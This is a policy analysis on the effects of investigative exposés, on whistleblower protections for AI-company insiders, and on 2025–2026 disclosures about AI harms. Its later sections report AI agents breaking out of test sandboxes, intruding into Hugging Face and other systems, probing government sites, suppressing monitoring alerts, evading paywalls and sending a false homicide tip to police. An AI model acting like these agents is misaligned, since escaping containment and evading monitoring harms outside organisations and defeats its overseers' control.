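The other exposés drew attention to harm that was under way. Americans already knew about two of these harms, deaths in cars and cancer from cigarettes. Nader gave them a different explanation for the car deaths, and the tobacco papers showed what the companies had known. An exposé can thus change who gets blamed without revealing a new danger, but only if there is some harm to blame someone for.

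### How much the public matters

Journalists tend to think that an exposé works by angering voters, who then force officials to act. David Protess and other researchers at Northwestern University tested this in the 1980s. Reporters told them about investigations before publication, so they could survey people before and after a story appeared. They also tracked what officials did.

*Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment on the effects of a single news report. The report made both the public and government policymakers consider the issue more important. But policy changed because the journalists had been working with government staff, and the shift in public opinion seems to have had little to do with it. The group's fourth study, *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1987), examined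 reporting on toxic waste. The public barely reacted, although policymakers changed their attitudes, and reforms again came from collaboration between reporters and officials.

*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess et al., 1991) brings together six such cases. According to the summary in Kaplan's dissertation on investigative reporters, *Investigating the Investigators* (2008), the stories sped up reform in all six cases and made the problem a priority for officials in five. In most of the six, officials announced their reforms before the journalists had finished publishing, a pattern the researchers called "coalition journalism". This also fits the earlier finding that press coverage affects how fast a bill moves through Congress more than whether it passes. According to Kramer's review of the book, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, public outcry sometimes led to no change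 in policy.

The researchers named three requirements for reform: officials who accepted that the problem was real, an available solution, and a favourable political climate. These resemble Kingdon's three streams. Reporters have been slow to accept the wider argument. In a 1989 survey of more than 900 investigative journalists, most still believed in the power of public outrage, and Kaplan found the same belief almost twenty years later.

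The design has a great advantage over the eight cases in the table, because the researchers chose the stories before anyone knew how they would turn out. But they chose only six stories, all from reporters willing to let academics watch them work.

Some of the famous cases look like coalition journalism. Nader advised Ribicoff's subcommittee while finishing his book, and lawyers for Mississippi flew the tobacco papers to a congressman. In others, the public played a direct part. The packers gave way in 1906 because customers had stopped buying, and the campaign in California needed hundreds of thousands of signatures. Officials in the Northwestern studies often treated an exposé as a chance to show leadership, which is easy when the reform has no powerful opponent. They may need public support more when a national industry is fighting them.

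Public opinion may also matter even when it hasn't changed. An official who announces a reform the day before a damaging story is presumably worried about how voters will react. Protess and his colleagues thought that officials acted to avoid being portrayed as part of the problem. A survey taken after the story would find no outrage, partly because the official had already dealt with the complaint.

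Studies of votes in Congress give the press a larger role. *Media versus Special Interests* (Dyck, Moss and Zingales, 2013) starts from the idea that voters are rationally ignorant. Learning about meat inspection takes effort, and one vote will almost never decide anything, so most people do not bother, while a packing company has good reason to follow the details. Magazines can reduce the gap by selling the information as entertainment. The paper finds that muckraking magazines affected how representatives and senators voted on regulation in the early twentieth century. It is broader than Law and Libecap's comparison of two Senate votes on food and drugs. Any such study has to deal with the possibility that these magazines sold best where people already wanted reform.

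*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2020) examined 425 votes in the U.S. House of Representatives between 2005 and 2014. When donors and constituents wanted different things, members were more likely to side with the donors, especially when unrelated events had drawn attention away from politics. Nyhan used the same kind of event to show that busy news weeks make presidential scandals less likely. Together, the two studies suggest that a crowded news week helps companies both by hiding a story and by making it easier for legislators to ignore their voters.

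Coverage seems to affect what people discuss much more than what they think. In a randomised experiment described in Harvard Magazine, news stories raised discussion of a policy area by about 63 per cent and moved opinion by only about 2 per cent.

Newspapers do too little investigative reporting because they bear the whole cost and receive almost none of the benefit. James Hamilton, an economist at Stanford, estimated in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016) that a dollar spent on an investigative story can return hundreds of dollars in benefits to society. He based this on a few investigations that had changed policy, so the figure can't be applied to the average one.

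### The exposés that changed little

People remember the exposés that worked, and often remember them as more effective than they were. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the media historian W. Joseph Campbell's view that famous stories turn into myths because the myths flatter journalists. *The Jungle* has become one of these myths. In the interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), Culpepper presented it as fact that packers ground poisoned rats into sausages, although neither official inquiry confirmed it.

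In five of the eight cases, someone had published much the same charge earlier, to little effect. The *Lancet* criticised the Chicago packinghouses in 1905. Other writers warned about pesticides before Carson, and Nader himself wrote about dangerous cars in 1959. *USA Today* reported the NSA's database of phone calls in 2006, and the *Guardian* reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in 2015.

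These pairs are a better test than the table because the facts stayed roughly the same while the outcome changed. In 2006 the government would not confirm the story about phone records, and in 2015 Facebook kept what it knew to itself. When the later accounts appeared, a signed court order and a named insider made denial nearly impossible. In 1959 Nader had no Senate inquiry, and nobody was following him. The comparison is imperfect because politics also changed between the accounts in each pair, and the earlier account may have prepared readers for the later one.

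Some well-documented exposés were never followed by a successful second attempt at regulation. In 2015 the news organisation Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public. The evidence resembled the tobacco papers, and the wrongdoer was just as clear. There was also a sponsor, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who spent a decade introducing bills that failed, according to Tanguay's review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*.

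Culpepper and Lee showed people an account of the Exxon story. After reading it, people in Britain, France and Germany wanted more climate regulation and cared more about the issue. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation, but Republicans' views did not change. By 2015 climate change was among the most partisan issues in American politics, so voters had already taken sides.

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, both parties condemned its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Yet left-leaning outlets mostly blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed his character and noted that he was a large Democratic donor. Their audiences divided in the same way. As in the Theranos case, much of the public came away thinking that the problem was one dishonest person.

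Accusers' own misconduct can draw attention away from the danger they expose. In the early 1990s, the television network ABC reported on unsafe food at Food Lion supermarkets, and NBC reported on the fire risk in General Motors trucks. ABC's producers had lied to get jobs in the stores, and NBC had fitted a truck with igniters before filming a crash. According to a study Kaplan describes, other journalists then wrote mostly about the networks' ethics, even though both reports had revealed serious risks to the public.

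### The optimistic reading

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee argue that corporate scandals can revive democracy. Large companies, they say, usually get the rules they want because few voters are paying attention. But the public also has what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, views that people hold but seldom express and that politicians therefore cannot measure. In a scandal, everybody learns about the same wrong at the same time.

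In surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries, they found that reading published articles about scandals consistently increased support for regulating companies. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to work best, but they did no better than a plain account of what the company had done. If that is right, victims' families may help a campaign more by continuing to lobby after everyone else has stopped than by persuading readers.

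Their best American example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis. A Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin obtained about two million emails from Goldman Sachs and found employees describing an investment they were selling to clients as a "shitty deal". Within days, Republican senators gave up blocking the bill, though they still disliked it. Officials could use the public's anger because the bill was already before the Senate and Levin had the power to demand documents. In 2018 Congress loosened some of the rules for a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

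The experiments show that scandals change what people tell pollsters, but not how often this leads to a law. Lee conceded to Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect might be small. He and Culpepper wanted to learn from the exceptions what is possible. That is a reasonable aim, but a reformer cannot use their book to predict the effect of the next exposé.

Culpepper also accepts that laws passed in anger may be poor. He told Kempf that governments will almost inevitably regulate too much at such moments and correct the excess later. He accepts this because companies win most of the time, and an occasional overreaction restores some balance. Kempf objected that governments more often pile new rules on top of bad ones. Culpepper answered that this is mainly a problem with rules that let local groups block government action, as in housing, and that he does not see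 it in most regulation of companies. The history of Dodd-Frank suggests that when governments do weaken rules, it may be because the industry kept lobbying after the public moved on, whether or not the rules were bad.

Tanguay admired the analysis but feared that a more hostile kind of populism is too strong for the hopeful ending to come true. The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks the evidence is strong but describes a period when a scandal could reach the whole country through programmes such as *60 Minutes*. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, has since bought CBS, which broadcasts *60 Minutes*, for his son David. Other billionaires control the *Washington Post*, Facebook and X. Culpepper and Lee discuss this ownership near the end of their book, but Karpf finds their remedies half-hearted.

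The cases give his worry some support, since both Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes*. But CBS held back Wigand's interview long before the Ellisons owned it, and Rupert Murdoch let the *Wall Street Journal* expose Theranos although he had invested in the company. Wigand's testimony came out because a rival of CBS, the *Journal*, printed it, while Carreyrou's reporting on Theranos depended on Murdoch's restraint. As fewer people own more of the press, insiders will have fewer rival outlets to turn to and will depend more on owners' restraint.

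## Whether people inside AI companies can speak out

Insiders supplied the evidence in the five most recent of the eight cases, from Merrell Williams's tobacco papers to Frances Haugen's slides. Exposés about AI will probably depend on insiders even more. An inspector could walk into a packinghouse in 1906, and anybody could count dead robins or look up the number of road deaths. But if a company discovers that an unreleased AI model can help people make a biological weapon, outsiders may never find out.

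AI companies run most of the tests on their own systems and keep the records of what goes wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry on subjects including safety practices and testing before release. It listed whistleblower protection among the main ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

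### The price of leaving OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he put nearly $2 million at risk.

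The day after the first article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first article, the company was telling former employees it would not hold them to the promise.

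No regulator or legislator had forced OpenAI to do this. The company competes with a few rivals for the same researchers, all of whom had a personal interest in the terms, so it had more to lose from delay than most companies caught in a scandal. But it could change its policy again, and former staff still had to keep its secrets.

That July, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI had also required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. Securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who report violations of securities law, but they offer little protection to someone who thinks an AI model is dangerous.

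### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
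3. They would let staff raise concerns in public as well, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The most far-reaching demand was to let people publish confidential information, though the signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous channel once a company had an adequate one.

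The central legal point of the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks its signatories feared were legal. A researcher who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model may have no violation to report, unlike an engineer whose employer illegally dumps toxic waste. Edward Snowden had a similar problem, since a court had approved the programmes he objected to.

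In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger whistleblower protection, conclude that if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, the law might not have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

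### What the laws cover

Several governments have since passed or considered protections for AI insiders.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
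| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, federal authorities, the employer | Job back and double back pay |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies; in some cases the public | Set by national law; employer must prove that it did not retaliate |
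| New York's labour law, as amended in 2022 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Job back, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |

None of the American texts protects someone who takes the same facts to a newspaper. They encourage insiders to report to officials, who may keep the matter confidential, so the texts would produce few exposés directly. The EU directive does protect public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the insider reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

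California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This clause probably would not cover an employee who learned that a chatbot was encouraging many separate users to harm themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. For example, earlier versions had covered contractors and unpaid advisers, whom companies often use to test models.

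The narrowing of SB 53's whistleblower protections to safety teams matters less for reports of illegal conduct, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute to the authorities. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who can show that the company lied about it can report a violation. Employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law lost the most.

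Under SB 53, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such cases are hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

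Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would give employees six years to bring a claim but offers no reward for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

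Sayidali and colleagues call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far because it protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken the law. The bill's wording is a little narrower. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), it protects people who disclose a failure to respond to such dangers. A company could argue that it was already working on the problem, and an employee might have to wait until the response had clearly fallen short, though she would need only a reasonable belief that it had.

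The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. Negotiators had not finished the defence bill by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's bill will die when the new Congress convenes in January unless it passes first. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and several have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee with subpoena power could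 demand records that an insider would otherwise have to copy in secret.

The state laws are also under pressure from Washington. Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill on the safety of the most powerful models, would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its Democratic author has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast describes the clause overriding state laws as covering transparency, audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's whistleblower sections might survive even if the rest of the law did not.

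The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, the limitation the Right to Warn signatories complained about. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so is now a breach that employees can report. The limitation therefore matters less as governments regulate AI more. The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent a protected report. It is less useful to the many researchers who work for American companies in California, since a European court could do little to get them their jobs back.

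In September 2026, New York State began asking employees of AI companies that may be breaking state law to come forward, according to *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026). It was in a better position to ask than most states because its labour law also protects workers who report dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's law as an exception for this reason.

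### Thirty whistleblowers

Legal protection does not always persuade insiders to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what led people in other industries to do so. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and included Chelsea Manning, Erin Brockovich and an engineer at Boeing. For each case, they used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields, leaving a field empty when the evidence was unclear.

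At least 26 of the 30 seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten also held a grudge, and eight had some hope of money. At least 14 had to overcome social pressure, 13 feared retaliation and 12 doubted that anybody would act on their report. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30, and four received death threats. Half went first to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 25 eventually went outside it.

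Beri and Baker acknowledge that these figures come from people whose reports succeeded and became famous. Only four sought anonymity. They think this reflects the sample, because a named person makes a better news story. The sample may also overstate moral motives, since a group that supports whistleblowers is likely to list admirable whistleblowers, and people who reported out of spite may have attracted less praise. Beri and Baker point to a study of drug industry whistleblowers, who stood to gain money from their lawsuits and still gave integrity as a leading motive, but that study relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts.

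Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office. It would accept anonymous tips, protect people's identities and advise those who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Employers could not retaliate, and witness protection would be available in cases involving threats of violence. The office would need publicity, visible support from officials and industry leaders, and enough staff to sort the tips. They also want it to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, at least matching the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays.

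The case for rewards depends mostly on laboratory experiments and the SEC's record, because only four of the 30 people reported through a process that could have paid them. Rewards would also have to be much larger than current American law allows. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker recognise this problem and say fines must exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

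### Secrets and false alarms

AI companies have legitimate secrets. A rival could save years of work by learning how a model was trained, and an employee may not know which details are harmless. But after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the law professor Sonia Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that secrecy about algorithms had become one of the main obstacles to holding companies accountable, and that whistleblower protection could help. Since 2016 federal law has let Americans disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who warns officials about a danger that breaks no law could still be sued for revealing secrets. Congress could fix this by extending the exemption to serious dangers, without protecting disclosures to the press.

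A whistleblower's report on how a model helps with a weapon might help someone build one, and a government office that collected such reports would attract spies. The office would need strong cybersecurity, which Beri and Baker recommend for a different reason, to protect whistleblowers' identities. Grassley's bill covers reports of weak security, including lapses that could let foreign governments steal AI technology. Protecting insiders could therefore make companies' secrets safer, even though some reports would reveal some of them.

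Insiders can also be wrong. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. Google said it had reviewed his claims and found them baseless, and most outside experts agreed. The company dismissed him the next month. Honest employees may also see one alarming test result without knowing that the problem was later fixed.

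Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little damage if the office rejects them. They do harm when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. But financial regulators can check a claim of fraud against accounts and trading records. Bommasani and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous science of testing AI models, so an AI office would sometimes have to judge warnings that experts disagree about.

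There is good reason to send insiders to officials first, because a mistaken report to an official harms the company much less than a mistaken front-page story. But officials can ignore a correct warning. The Federal Trade Commission had known since 2011 that Facebook was sharing friends' data with apps, and the practice continued for years. If officials similarly failed to act on a warning about an AI company, an insider in Europe could go to a newspaper and keep the law's protection, while one in California could not.

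## What disclosures about AI have led to so far

Since August 2025 the public has learned about dangers from AI in three main ways. Journalists and users have exposed harm from chatbots. Companies and their victims have announced that AI agents broke into outside systems. Employees have warned of worse to come. By December 2026 these disclosures had set off many investigations, lawsuits and bills but had produced little new binding law, and legislators had started work on most of that law before the disclosure that seems to have prompted it.

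### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. According to Dawn's reprint of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Meta let the chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The same day, Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, who fell on his way to meet a woman who was really a Meta chatbot.

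Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day to demand documents. Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had admitted the reports were true and had made retractions only after the rules became public.

Senator Edward Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about the chatbots in September 2023. In a second letter, which cited Reuters, he said that Meta had still not answered serious questions about their effect on young people's mental health. In April 2025 the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had warned that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, which the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported, according to Common Dreams. Meta could dismiss such accounts as misuse or malfunction, but it could not dismiss a document of rules written by its own staff, just as the government could not deny the court order that Snowden leaked.

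In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. It used its power to gather information for a study, which does not itself lead to a penalty.

California went further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13. Companies must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and try to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. But Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, and the state Senate had passed it in June, two months before the Reuters story. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day he signed SB 243.

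Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides probably influenced SB 243 more than Reuters' reporting did. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and she campaigned for Padilla's bill. On August 26, 2025, shortly before the California legislature's final votes, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI. The two families gave legislators named victims, as parents campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act have done.

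States have since taken up the families' argument. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Eight more state attorneys general sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. California has also passed a second law to protect children who use companion chatbots and another on toys that contain chatbots (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The New Mexico judge's order on Meta's own chatbots came in a case the state filed in 2023.

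### The Grok images

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The pictures appeared publicly on X, so nobody had to leak anything and xAI could not deny that it was happening.

Officials reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The British government brought into force the offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed in June 2025.

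In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify its requirements. After the Grok images, EU legislators added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The amended law entered into force on July 27, 2026, with the bans taking effect on December 2, according to the National Law Review.

Of all the disclosures about AI, this one most plausibly caused a binding rule. It helped that hardly anybody would defend the practice and that the EU was already moving a bill it wanted to pass for other reasons. But the same law delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

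### AI agents that broke out of tests

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions on its own, such as running programs or using websites. Developers test agents for dangerous skills, including hacking, in computer environments they try to seal off from the internet. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion, which had taken place between July 11 and 13. Its chief executive called it "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI concluded on July 20 that agents from one of its own tests were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

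Anthropic followed on July 30, disclosing that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. Here the developer was the first to report the incidents, but it did so more than three months after the earliest tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed U.S. government websites that summer. Other reports described test agents entering Australia's Medicare portal and similar failures at Meta and Google. Outside researchers found more cases, which they linked to OpenAI. On October 9 Anthropic published a report on its models' unintended behaviour, which included sending a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and evading paywalls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*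 (2026). Anthropic said the practical effect had been minimal. By November, according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

Newspapers exposed little about the 2026 incidents, and much of what people know about them comes from the developers' own reports. In earlier cases, from *The Jungle* to the Facebook Files, an outsider or a former employee usually had to reveal what the accused wanted to keep quiet. Self-reporting made official confirmation almost unnecessary, but it also let the companies choose the date and the wording. OpenAI's account focused on the behavior of the agents, which it said went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", while Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

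### What companies have to report

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide when to disclose incidents because American law rarely required disclosure. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, found no general federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has done concrete harm.

Some older disclosure rules cover particular incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was still privately owned in the summer of 2026. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If agents break out of a test but expose no such data, the incident may fall under neither rule.

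California's SB 53 comes closest to a general duty to report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to draw out that behaviour.

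The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and he said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

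Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but not to the public.

Stock-market filings give an idea of what companies disclose about AI without a specific duty to do so. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents since 2016 to the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company had not listed that type of risk before the incident or in its next report afterwards. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which can hurt the company itself, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the specific incidents in their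 filings. The figures leave out companies that do not file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as disclosures made elsewhere, such as on a company's website. They also depend mostly on an AI model's reading of the documents, though it agreed closely with a human reader on a sample.

### Warnings from employees

Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July 2026, two years after the Right to Warn letter. By October, employees and executives had made several calls for government intervention in the development of the most powerful models, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

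The resignation that drew the most attention came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Giella counts him among the year's whistleblowers, but unlike Frances Haugen, who released documents, he offered only a prediction and a description of what his colleagues thought.

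Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI models were outpacing safety measures, though he had probably started writing it before Coxon resigned. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but these promises are voluntary.

Officials took insiders' warnings more seriously once there were also incidents to cite. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 25 attorneys general cited both when they urged Congress to regulate the largest models. They asked for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and for government investigations of incidents, with the findings made public. They also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

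### How governments have responded

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Did it begin before the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Binding since January 2026 | Yes, as a bill from January 2025 |
| EU bans on sexual images | Binding since December 2, 2026 | The bill did, but the bans did not |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes |
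| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Yes, passed in 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 on safety audits | Enacted in 2026 | Probably |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Subpoenas binding, outcome pending | Reportedly |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Pending | No |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Pending | No, but it relies on older laws |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
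| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Introduced two days after |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Yes, as a draft from June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal to Congress | Yes, as a framework from June 2026 |

By early December, no new safety statute had clearly resulted from the agent incidents. California and New York had already passed their laws in 2025. Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits, but it probably approved the bill, SB 315, before the attack on Hugging Face, because its legislature normally finishes its main session in May. California also enacted laws in the autumn of 2026 that set up a system for approving AI auditors. The July disclosures may have helped those laws pass, since the final votes probably came within weeks of them. California legislators must introduce bills by February but can rewrite them later, as they did with the 2018 privacy law.

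Enforcement under older laws moved faster. A group of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hawley opened his Senate inquiry into the company in September. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incident widened an existing investigation, as Christopher Wylie's disclosures widened the British data regulator's in 2018.

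On November 16, four months after the attack, Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that are not specific to AI. He alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, the claim New Mexico used against Meta, and that its safety assurances broke the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

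Part of Bonta's evidence comes from what OpenAI published about itself. He cites its October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency and says it has not answered his office's detailed questions. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less next time, much as Meta's lawyers reportedly did after Haugen's leak. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive, because companies could also be penalized for staying silent.

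### The White House accord

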